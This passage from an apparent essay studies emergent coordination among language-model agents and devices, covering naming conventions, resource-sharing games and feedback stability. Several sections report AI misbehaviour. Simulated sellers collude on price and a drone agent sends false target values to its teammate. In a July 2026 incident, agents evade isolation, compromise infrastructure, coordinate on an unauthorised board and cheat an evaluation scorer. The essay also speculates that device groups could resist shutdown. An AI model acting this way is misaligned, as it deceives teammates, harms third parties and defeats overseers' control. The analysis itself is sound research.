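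*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies such scores to a guessing game. Ten language-model agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents exchange no messages and do not know how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

In one example, ten agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to 43. If all ten name 4, the total is 40, and if all ten then move to 5, it is 50. Agents that all reason the same way alternate between these totals forever. They can succeed if three move to 5 while seven stay at 4, but nobody assigns these roles.

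Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, under each of three conditions. Some groups had plain instructions. In others, each agent had its own invented personality, and in the rest the agents had personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the scores compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

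Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is the group's error and Xₖ is the guess of agent k, measured from an equal share of the target. A positive Ψ points to synergy. Information that several agents share counts against the score more than once, so a negative Ψ does not rule synergy out.

The score was significantly positive in every condition when pooled over all groups, but the evidence for single groups is thin. Only about 3.5% of them passed the usual 5% significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. On a score for pairs of agents, 32% of groups passed. Riedl then tried a stricter baseline, made from simulated agents that search without coordinating, and sorted the guesses into three classes instead of two. Only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy on the pair score. The case for complementary roles is therefore reasonable in that condition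 and weak in the other two.

The groups in the three conditions found the number about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs different roles and a common direction. The instructions gave every agent the aim of matching the number, and only the division of roles arose without anyone asking for it, so the experiment is about an emergent capability rather than an emergent goal.

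Riedl repeated the game with four other models, running 100 groups for each model and condition.

| Model | Plain | Personalities | Personalities and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Each percentage is the share of groups that found the number. The first row matters most for edge devices, since most of the local models in Moghaddam and colleagues' survey were no larger than the model in that row. Most groups of this small model overshot in one direction and then the other, without settling into roles. The instruction that helped the larger models coordinate seems, if anything, to have made the small one do worse.

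More capable models had a different problem. Qwen3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes got stuck when a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high. It looked for a whole number between them, although other agents had more likely changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering it more than once. Group size also affected the results. In 7,150 preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

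### A preference that no member started with

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found something that looks more like a group's own goal. Their populations had 24 agents. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The agents' instructions did not mention a population, and they earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

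Nevertheless, every population came to use a single name. This happened by about round 15 with three of the four models and took longer with the fourth, the oldest. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from 26 letters.

Some names won far more often than they would if all were equally good. The researchers traced the cause in a version with only two names, Q and M. An agent running Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. Agents nearly always kept their name after a match and nearly always switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared at the third meeting, when an agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M with a probability of 0.85, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q with a probability of only 0.45. Averaged over the likely histories, the probability of choosing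 M was now 56%. Every match made further matches on the same name more likely, so M's lead grew until the whole population used it.

A test of one fresh agent would miss this bias, because an agent that has not yet interacted with another shows no preference for M. We can predict the outcome by assuming that the population prefers M, so by Dennett's standard the population has acquired a preference that nobody gave it.

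The preference also survives some interference. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival name to populations that had already agreed on a name. The share of these agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was in place. In the 2% case, the population was 48, so one such agent was enough. Populations of Llama 3.1 that began in full agreement on Q switched to M without any such agents.

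This still falls short of the chargers that work around an obstacle, because nothing in the experiment shows the agents finding a new way to reach M. The population drifts back to M from different starting points, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Ashery and colleagues similarly describe the stronger name as having a deeper basin of attraction. The finding still matters for safety because a population could settle on a habit of yielding to one kind of vehicle just as it settles on a harmless letter.

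### Collusion and conformity in small trials

Conflicting interests make a group's aims harder to identify. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each. The cheapest seller won each round, so competition should have pushed prices down to about 10. The sellers could message one another, but no prompt mentioned joint pricing. Over ten rounds, prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

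Under the same paper's formal definition of collusion, sellers must earn more than competition would allow, and a seller who undercuts must lose in the long run because the others respond. The second condition is close to the test for a group goal because it concerns what happens when someone disturbs the pattern. But the experiment measured only prices. To check the second condition, the researchers would have had to force one seller to undercut and see whether the others brought prices back up.

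Agents formed alliances in a contest for cheap computing time, where an agent that had finished a stage of work could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent promoted the third and never the second. One log recorded the reason as "Creating an ally". When promotion was free, the two allies tended to use up the cheap hours, and the remaining agent could not finish. A fee of 80 dollars made this less common. The agents had instructions to minimise their own spending, and the alliance helped them do so while promotion was cheap.

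The paper also includes a drone simulation, which is closer to real-world use. One drone had the full map and passed on the values of possible targets to a second drone that could not check them. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values were false. Most of the false reports swapped the values 1 and 2, and in one case the paper describes in detail, this led the second drone to take poorer targets and left better ones to the first. The designers had written the selfish goal into the prompt, but they had not asked the first drone to lie in pursuit of it.

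A group of agents can produce harmful results without any selfish motive. In a news-checking test, seven agents gathered popular reports of a false story and three checked specialist sources. The agent that combined their findings wrongly accepted the story at the end of six of ten runs. In a medical test, a simulated senior clinician always recommended the wrong treatment. The final plan never followed this recommendation in ten runs with neutral prompts, but followed it in all ten when the later agents' prompts described the clinician as highly experienced. That wording gave one member too much weight, which explains the result better than the deliberate pursuit of a wrong answer that an outsider might suspect.

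### The message board of July 2026

A far larger group of agents coordinated in July 2026, although their operator, OpenAI, had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

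Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated an attack lasting several days that AI agents coordinated on a shared message board nobody had authorised (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board between 7 and 13 July. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack, a figure noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports.

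The agents were working on a task people had set them. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and quoted OpenAI's statement that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". METR's later reconstruction gives a somewhat different motive, which was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt adds that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days working on getting the scorer to accept it.

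This is strong evidence of unplanned coordination, with the board serving much the same purpose as the marks in stigmergy. The evidence that the goal belonged to the group is weaker. OpenAI calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and the evaluators certainly did not want cheating, but a single agent can also cheat to get a high score. If one agent without a board would have tried the same thing, the group added skill and persistence to an aim that its members already had. Repeating the test without the board would help settle this. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, which also counts against a single common purpose.

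The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August that the company had asked them to limit their review to events from 7 to 13 July. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so it is risky to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote. The agents also ran in data centres on highly capable models, so the incident is not direct evidence about chargers or robots.

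### General ability from narrow parts

Tomašev and colleagues argued in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a group of narrower AI agents instead of a single model. AGI usually means AI that can handle most intellectual tasks about as well as people can.

The argument begins from the fact that a group of systems can have a general ability that no single member has. Hammond and colleagues imagine one system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals. If linked in a loop of testing and revision, the three could design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is a real example. A short-sighted "actor", which chooses actions, and a passive "critic", which evaluates them, can together learn to plan far ahead.

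Software agents are also better suited than termites to forming a collective, because they can share information, copy themselves and change their behaviour quickly. Standards for connecting them already exist, and each manufacturer has its own commercial reason to connect its products. A general system could therefore emerge without anybody deciding to build it. It might also go untested. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test today's systems in isolation, and that a combination can lack safety properties that each part has.

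A group of devices could acquire a goal nobody gave it because its members depend on each other. Suppose a delivery robot needs a charger to finish its round, the charger needs a forecast from the network, and the network needs the robot's reports. Each can do its own task better if the others keep running, so the group might come to resist a shutdown even if no member would act to preserve itself. Hammond and colleagues raise this possibility in general terms. Since July 2026, supporters of the argument can also cite a case in which hundreds of agents kept a joint technical project going for days, although their operator had meant to isolate them.

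### Slow chips, rival makers and missing purposes

Limited power and bandwidth are a serious barrier to a long research project on edge devices, but hardly any barrier to a convention about names, because even a microcontroller can store which of two options worked last time. Suppose that the 70,000 messages on the board had averaged 100 tokens. Each of the 1,200 agents would have written about 5,800 tokens, which the Hailo chip that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested could produce in about 14 minutes. Reading would take more computation, since an agent that read the whole board would have to process seven million tokens. The work between messages, such as writing and testing code, would take more still.

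Devices from different makers also lack a common training signal, since nobody trains all the devices on a street together. The experiments by Riedl and by Ashery and colleagues weaken this objection, because their agents coordinated without further training. Those agents did receive feedback that linked them, either a group total or whether a meeting between agents succeeded. Devices on a street get similar feedback through tariffs, queues and near-collisions, though it is noisier and often late.

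Incompatibility between products is a better reason for doubt. Ashery and colleagues used a single model in each population and list mixtures of models as future work. Agents from two makers may attach different meanings to the same message, as the charger and the car did with "later". But differences can also help. Riedl and Rosas note that perfect copies provide only redundant information, so they have nothing to divide up unless something makes them behave differently. Rival products already differ, but they may lack the common direction that Riedl's successful groups also had.

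The hardest step is from being connected to having a goal. More links give a group more information and more ways to act, but the group will not favour one result over another unless something selects actions by their effect on the whole. An operator can do this by retraining a fleet to improve a total such as energy sold, but then the operator has supplied the goal, perhaps without noticing everything it entails. Members can also bring the same aim with them, as the agents in July did. The remaining possibility, that mutual dependence alone creates a goal, would justify the most worry, but so far only reasoning and invented examples support it. The patchwork argument is therefore much more convincing about capabilities than about goals.

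### From simulations to devices

Of these findings, the one about conventions is the most likely to carry over to small devices. A simple mathematical model, in which agents remember names and reuse those that worked, reproduces how the language models in Ashery's experiment came to agree. Delivery robots that pass on the left or the right and adjust after near-collisions are in roughly the same situation. They could settle on one side without anyone programming it, and a few older robots with fixed software might push the rest to the other side. It is impossible to guess how many this would take, because the share needed in experiments ranged from 2% to 67%.

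Groups of edge devices will probably also develop hidden biases, but different ones from those Ashery and colleagues found. Those biases arose from slight asymmetries in how a model reacts to its recent history, and the asymmetries differ between models. The agents in the experiment met at random and ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or on Llama models with 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens with small models or with devices that meet the same few neighbours every day.

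Complementary roles look less likely on small hardware, given how badly the 8-billion-parameter model did in Riedl's game. Engineers could still train small models to take up roles, which the experiment did not try. Huang and colleagues found collusion and false reports in simulations, but they did few runs, and the agents had explicit incentives and no radio links that could fail. A real drone that relays target values would also have sensor errors, so its operator would have to distinguish deliberate false reports from bad readings.

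A long joint project like the one in July needs much more capable models than a charger or a doorbell can hold. But small devices do not always compute their decisions locally. If the chargers, robots and junctions on a street all send their difficult decisions to the same cloud model, the limits of their chips no longer apply to those decisions.

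## Competition for a shared resource

Devices that send the same question to the same model will often get the same answer, which causes trouble when the question is whether to use a scarce resource. Suppose seven cars on a street want to charge from a cable that can supply only two of them at full power. Each car's software decides whether to start now or wait, and the better choice depends on what the other six cars do. If all seven rely on the same forecast and it predicts low demand, they all start, which makes the forecast wrong and overloads the cable even though no car's software is faulty. If it predicts high demand, they all wait and the cable goes unused.

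### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the same difficulty using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up, and the 100 people know only the attendance in past weeks. No forecasting method can be right for everyone, because if all of them used it, their response would make its forecast wrong.

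Arthur gave each simulated person a few simple forecasting rules, chosen at random. If the last five weeks brought 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people, a rule that repeats last week's number predicts 35, so a person using it goes to the bar. A rule that repeats the number from five weeks ago predicts 76, so a person using it stays at home. Everyone followed whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance averaged 60, although the people who went kept changing. Arthur's explanation is that a one-sided mix of rules corrects itself. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, so the rules that predicted low numbers would prove more accurate and more people would follow them.

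In their review, *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) report that the average attendance was a by-product of an unbiased set of rules rather than of self-organisation, and that other sets can do worse. Arthur noted that if every rule predicted that fewer than 60 people would go, all 100 would always go. He left readers to work out what would happen if everybody held the same rules, which is roughly the situation of a fleet whose devices run the same model.

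### Frequency and severity

The cars could also decide at random. If N devices compete for C places and each asks independently with probability p = C/N, average demand equals capacity. The probability that demand A exceeds capacity is

P(A > C) = 1 − Σₐ (N choose a) pᵃ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ,

with a running from 0 to C. For seven cars and two places, p is 2/7. No car asks in 9.5% of rounds, one asks in 26.6% and two ask in 31.9%, so the cable is overloaded in the remaining 32%. The variance of demand is Np(1 − p), or about 1.4.

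This calculation assumes that the cars decide independently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance when every pair of devices has the same correlation ρ:

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If all seven cars follow the same coin flip, ρ is 1 and the variance is 10. The cars might instead split into two groups of three and one car on its own, with one coin flip for each group.

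| Who shares a coin | Rounds with overload | Variance of demand | Average excess requests per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32% | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 49% | 3.9 | 0.87 |
| All seven | 29% | 10 | 1.43 |

The single coin causes overloads least often, but each one involves seven requests for two places. When the cars toss separate coins, two thirds of the overloads are only one request too many, and all seven cars ask together only about once in 6,400 rounds. This difference matters because a fuse that can handle three cars may blow with seven. The single coin also leaves the cable idle in five rounds out of seven and serves 0.57 cars per round on average, compared with 1.54 for separate coins. A report on such a system therefore needs to give the size of overloads and the unused capacity as well as the overload rate.

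Mori and Johnson write that positive correlation makes overload more likely when average demand equals capacity. This is true for the group sizes they tested. With four devices and two places, the overload rate rises from 31.25% when each device flips its own coin to 50% when all four copy one coin. The seven-car example shows that the claim isn't true in general, although positive correlation always raises the variance of total demand.

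The coin's odds are also hard to set in practice. Chakraborti and colleagues give C/N as the equilibrium probability of going to the bar on a single night. They point out that a customer can count the seats (C) but not the people who might come (N). A car has the same problem unless someone tells it how many others want to charge.

### How learning can produce a herd

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the bar problem to a simpler one, the minority game. Each of N players chooses one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. In the easiest version to analyse, player i's choice aᵢ is +1 or −1, A is the sum of all the choices, and player i receives −aᵢA. The payoffs add up to −A², so larger swings in A mean larger losses for the group as a whole. If each player chooses by flipping a fair coin, the variance of A is N.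 If a fixed share of the players moves together, the variance grows with N², so ten times as many players means a hundred times the variance.

The review shows how learning can take a group from the first case to the second. Suppose that every device keeps a score U for how well one side has done lately and chooses that side with probability

[1 + tanh(ΓU)]/2,

where Γ sets how strongly it reacts to the score. If all the devices start with the same score and Γ is below 2, the swings are about as large as with coins. Above 2, a share of the devices reacts to the same chance fluctuation and herds. A device that responds quickly to evidence might do well alone, but a group of them can do worse than slower ones. Giving the devices different starting scores makes herding less likely.

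Learning can also work better than tossing coins. In the original game, each player has a few fixed tables that say which side to choose after each pattern of recent results, and uses the table that has worked best. With two tables per player, the swings are smallest at about 0.4 patterns per player, where they are smaller than with coin tosses. When players far outnumber patterns, too many players use similar tables and herd onto the same side.

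Another remedy is to let only some of the losers switch. Suppose 101 robots choose between two lifts, and 71 pick the left one and lose because it is more crowded. If all 71 switch, all 101 arrive at the right one next time. Instead, each loser can switch with probability (|A| − 1)/(N + |A|), where N is the number of robots and |A| is the difference in size between the two groups. Here the probability is 40/142, or about 0.28, so around 20 robots switch and the split becomes about 51 to 50. Random delays for vehicle chargers use a related idea. The switching rule works very quickly, but each robot must know the number of robots and the size of the imbalance.

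### Seven small language models

These models of competition used simple algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, replaced them with small language models. Seven agents ran on six models of 124 to 410 million parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one GPT-2 model used twice. In each round, every agent either requested a shared resource of capacity C or held back.

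Each model received a string of digits such as "3,1,2,4,", which recorded how many agents had asked in recent rounds, and assigned probabilities to the digits that might come next. Software outside the agent then added up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The result, q, is the model's implied forecast that there will be room. Each agent also had a disposition pᵢ between 0 and 1, and it asked with probability

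p_eff = pᵢq + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − q).

For example, if q is 0.3, an agent with a disposition of 1 follows the forecast and asks with probability 0.3, while an agent with a disposition of 0 asks with probability 0.7. A disposition of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.5 whatever the model predicts. If demand stayed within capacity, the agents that had asked scored +1 and the others −1. In an overload, the scores were reversed.

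Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Agents | How Johnson obtained the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coins set to C/N | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions adapt | Calculation |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts | Simulation |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions adapt | Simulation |
| 5 | As level 4, with agents that also form groups | Simulation |

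He ran levels 3 to 5 with 20 random seeds at each capacity from 1 to 6, for 500 rounds per run, and discarded the first 50 rounds of each. When capacity was scarce, level 1 had the lowest overload rate and level 2 the highest. Levels 4 and 5 did best from C = 4 upwards, where their overload rate fell close to zero. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, and runs with 11 and 15 agents gave a similar crossover.

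Group formation helped when the resource was scarce and hurt when it was abundant. With 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Seven agents usually split into groups of 3, 3 and 1. Johnson's explanation is that groups of three limit the variance, because all seven agents can no longer move as one herd. That can't be the whole explanation, because he measures how often overload happens, which can increase even as variance falls. In the coin example, splitting a single herd into the same groups reduced the variance from 10 to 3.9 but raised the overload rate from 29% to 49%.

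When C = 1, the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting while the group fails. But an agent also counts as winning when it holds back during an overload. Demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least 76 of the 84 percentage points came from holding back during overloads. If the other agents' behavior had not changed, an agent that never requested the resource would have won about 91% of rounds without ever getting it.

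### The same crossover without any AI

The crossover near 0.5 may have little to do with language models. The seven dispositions started evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so they added up to 3.5. If all seven models made the same forecast q, expected demand would be

3.5q + 3.5(1 − q) = 3.5,

whatever the forecast was. The real forecasts differed and the dispositions changed over time, but Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stayed around 3 to 4 even when there was room for more. This is also the average demand from seven fair coins, so it's worth checking how often plain coins overload the resource.

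| Capacity C | Coins set to C/7 | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse up to C = 3 and better from C = 4, the same crossover Johnson found. Their 94% overload rate at C = 1 is close to the 91.5% in his simulation. Most likely, any group whose members ask about half the time will overload a small resource and leave part of a large one unused. At C = 5 the fair coins rarely cause an overload, but they leave at least 1.5 places empty on average, which the overload rate doesn't measure. The coins do not explain the difference between levels 4 and 5, or the herding at level 2, so some of Johnson's findings may depend on how the agents learn.

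Level 1 also had an unfair advantage when it won under scarcity. One of the paper's tables describes its agents as identical language models, but the methods section defines them as independent coin flips with the probability already set to C/N, which makes average demand equal to capacity. The paper says that devices know neither C nor N. At levels 3 to 5, the outside software used C to turn forecasts into probabilities, but nothing set average demand equal to capacity.

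This undermines Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware". Using identical firmware doesn't determine how often the cars ask to charge, and if the firmware also learns from results, it resembles level 2, which performed worst. The evidence better supports having the charger operator measure demand and capacity and tell the cars how often to ask.

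The groups at level 5 were also programmed. Agents built up loyalty to a group that did well, and when their loyalty ran low, they left for a group with a disposition closer to their own. Johnson acknowledges that this behavior was added from outside and that nobody knows whether devices would form such groups by themselves. The experiment therefore shows how groups affect demand but gives no evidence that devices will form them.

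Johnson argues that the small population and small models are realistic, since perhaps 3 to 15 devices might meet at a junction with no connection to the cloud. The number of devices is plausible, but the models are less realistic. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and some of the prototypes that Moghaddam and colleagues surveyed used local models about twenty times as large as Johnson's largest. The models in Johnson's study also did nothing but continue a string of digits, with no prompt that mentioned a resource or gave them anything to reason about. All the runs used a data-centre graphics processor, and Johnson names tests on physical devices as a next step.

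### Larger models in groups of three and four

Johnson cites his earlier paper with Mori as a check that the overloading isn't due to the use of small models. That paper tested commercial models in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. If each agent independently tried for a place with probability C/N (places divided by agents), they would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds, or in 25.9% with three agents and one place.

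This game differed from Johnson's. The agents knew N and C, received written rules, and had instructions to maximise their own score. Some also had a personality, such as optimistic or cautious. We can therefore learn from the comparison about language models that reason over a prompt, but it doesn't replicate the experiment with seven small models.

The coin baseline is also a demanding standard for agents that are trying to win. If three agents each ask with probability 1/2, the fourth wins by asking when at most one of the others asks, which happens half the time. It wins by waiting only when all three ask, which happens one time in eight, so it should ask. All four agents have this incentive until each asks in about 65% of rounds, at which point asking and waiting win equally often and the overload rate is 57%. The smaller models did about as well as self-interested players who understood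 the game, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. To reach the baseline's 31.25%, agents would have had to give up points for the group, which nobody had told them to do.

Something other than size may explain the difference between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs varied in several ways at once, including personalities and the method of adding randomness, and they give no confidence intervals for the comparison. Personality had a large effect on the overload rate. In runs with three large-model agents and one place, the rate was 25% when all three agents were cautious, 70% when they were contrarian, 81% when they followed trends and 89% when they were optimistic. A slightly different mix of personalities could account for a 19-point gap.

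The 72.5% overload rate seems inconsistent with another figure in the paper. With four agents and two places, an overload needs at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 large-model agents from groups of four into a cluster whose members averaged 21%. Unless the two figures describe different runs, one of them is wrong. Twenty agents in groups of four also amount to only five runs.

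In Mori and Johnson's three-agent runs with a single personality, overloads happened because the agents asked too often, although Mori and Johnson blame correlated reasoning. Their measure of diversity ranges from 1, when all agents act alike, to N, the number of agents, when their actions are uncorrelated. In these runs it was between 2.88 and 2.98, close to the maximum of 3. Three agents that each ask independently in 80% of rounds would overload a single place 90% of the time. A designer needs to know which problem a system has, because making the agents more different from one another won't help if their average demand is too high.

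In some experiments, people seem to manage this kind of game better than language models do. According to *The Coordination Gap* (2026), when people choose whether to enter a market with limited room, the number who enter settles near capacity, even though individual choices remain hard to predict. But Mori and Johnson cite other experiments in which people swung between extremes, so it is too early to say that language models are worse at this than people.

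### What newer experiments add

Nobody seems to have repeated Johnson's experiment independently or run it on real devices, but several other groups have put language models into similar situations.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents could talk to those nearby and had no instruction to visit the bar. Most went anyway, and over ten runs the number inside settled slightly above the threshold. When the bar became crowded, though, "stay" fell from 76.5% to 42.4% of the actions taken inside it. Agents that had been there longest were the least likely to leave.

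When researchers changed "bar" to "library" in the prompt, the agents stopped gathering in groups before they went in. This is awkward for engineers, because demand for a shared resource may depend on the word used for it.

More information about the other agents doesn't necessarily help. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran ten identical agents on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to fit on some edge devices. By default, each agent received only a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. In their version of El Farol, the group tended to do worse as the number of links rose, although not at every step. They attribute this to agents responding more strongly to one another's past choices. The result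 comes from one model, with 12 runs per setting.

Two studies by a Tokyo group come closest to the example of seven cars copying one coin. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes groups of four agents that each had to decide separately whether to take part, where the group did best if a third of them did. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long random code unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the code as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

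When each agent had a different code, this worked about as well as flipping independent coins. When the whole group shared one code, the average participation rate stayed the same, but 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, against 19% and 22% expected by chance. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share taking part and one third. The average loss would be 0.056 with independent coins and 0.22 if all four agents copied one coin. With the shared code, it was 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently still left 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups unanimous.

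Codes that differ between agents can also cause trouble. One common type begins with the time of its creation, so codes made at the same moment share their first digits. Those digits currently represent a small number, and with such codes more than nine in ten agents took part. These codes shifted the average participation rate, whereas the shared code left the average unchanged but made the agents' choices correlated. Testing one device at a time could reveal the wrong average but would not reveal the correlation.

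The other study, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents share two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents each had one job left. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the number completed was

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2),

where m agents chose A and b chose B. A perfect division completes eight jobs. The best independent coin, which picks A about 74% of the time, completes 7.40 on average.

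All the agents then saw a correct record that A was working again after being out of service. Four of the five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards B and completed 4.88. Telling two of the models that nine agents were still waiting did not solve the problem, and every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent still chose A. Greater capability did not prevent crowding here, but the study gives no clear sign that it made crowding worse.

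The researchers then added a number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.12 jobs when all nine agents in a group had the same number and 7.25 when each had a different one. Gemini completed 5.50 and 7.25, respectively. Each server's overall share of requests hardly changed, so the gain came from making the agents' choices less correlated. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna nearly did. An operator who wants devices to spread out would therefore do better to let ordinary code make the random choice than to rely on a model to use a number in its prompt.

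This study also gives some support to Johnson's more general point that whether similar behaviour does harm depends on scarcity. In the two models tested, sending everything to A did no harm when only six jobs were waiting or when the agents had a second round to finish. Similarly, seven cars on the street with the same software do no harm if the cable can supply all seven.

In a simpler test, server A could take six jobs and server B two from the start. The 16 GPT-6 Luna agents in each group saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose A. The ten that A turned away all moved to B, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. Robots make the same mistake when they all switch lifts after failing to get one. When the researchers hid the request counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the group finished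 its jobs sooner.

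## Feedback, delay and devices that react at the same moment

The agents that all moved to server B and then all returned to server A acted on request counts from the previous round, which were out of date by the time the agents moved. Much simpler devices can swing back and forth in the same way. A feedback controller measures a result, compares it with a target and corrects part of the difference. When several controllers measure the same result, each correction changes what the others measure next, so a controller that is stable alone may not be stable in a group.

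### Chargers that never settle

Suppose that every charger on a shared cable reads the total load once a minute and changes its own power by half the gap between that load and the cable's limit. A single charger shrinks a gap of 8 kilowatts to 4, then 2, then 1. If n chargers read the meter at the same moment, their corrections add up to n/2 times the gap, so

gap(t+1) = (1 − n/2) × gap(t).

Any one of these chargers would pass a test on its own, but their combined behavior depends on how many there are. Two chargers close the gap in one step. Three overshoot, but each swing is half the size of the last. Four alternate indefinitely between 8 kilowatts of spare capacity and 8 kilowatts of excess load. With five, the swings grow by half every minute until the chargers reach their power limits or a fuse blows.

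The outcome also depends on timing. If the five chargers take turns within the minute and the meter is up to date, each halves the gap left by the one before, so the gap shrinks from 8 kilowatts to 0.25 in one round.

Taking turns helps much less when the readings are old. If the meter's reports arrive a minute late, the rule for chargers that act together becomes

gap(t+1) = gap(t) − (n/2) × gap(t−1).

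Now two chargers are enough to keep the load swinging forever, with the gap going through 8, 8, 0, −8, −8 and 0 kilowatts and then repeating. The extra minute has halved the number of chargers the rule can tolerate. A manufacturer could choose a smaller correction, but the safe size depends on how many other chargers share the cable, which the manufacturer doesn't know. Slow software also adds delay, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) treats a language model's response time as a delay of this kind.

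### Ten cars in a line

Cars on a motorway react mostly to the car in front, so a disturbance travels backwards from car to car. A line of cars has string stability if the disturbance shrinks as it travels. The gain Γ is the size of one car's change in speed divided by the size of the change in the car ahead. If every car has the same gain, the disturbance after n cars is Γⁿ times the original.

With a gain of 1.1 per car, a slowdown of 5 km/h at the front of a line of ten cars grows to about 13 km/h at the back. With a gain of 0.95, it shrinks to about 3 km/h. In a single car, a passenger would hardly notice the difference between these gains.

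Late reactions increase the gain. When a car brakes late, the gap ahead of it shrinks, and the car must then go slower than the one in front to restore the gap. The next car has to respond to a larger slowdown.

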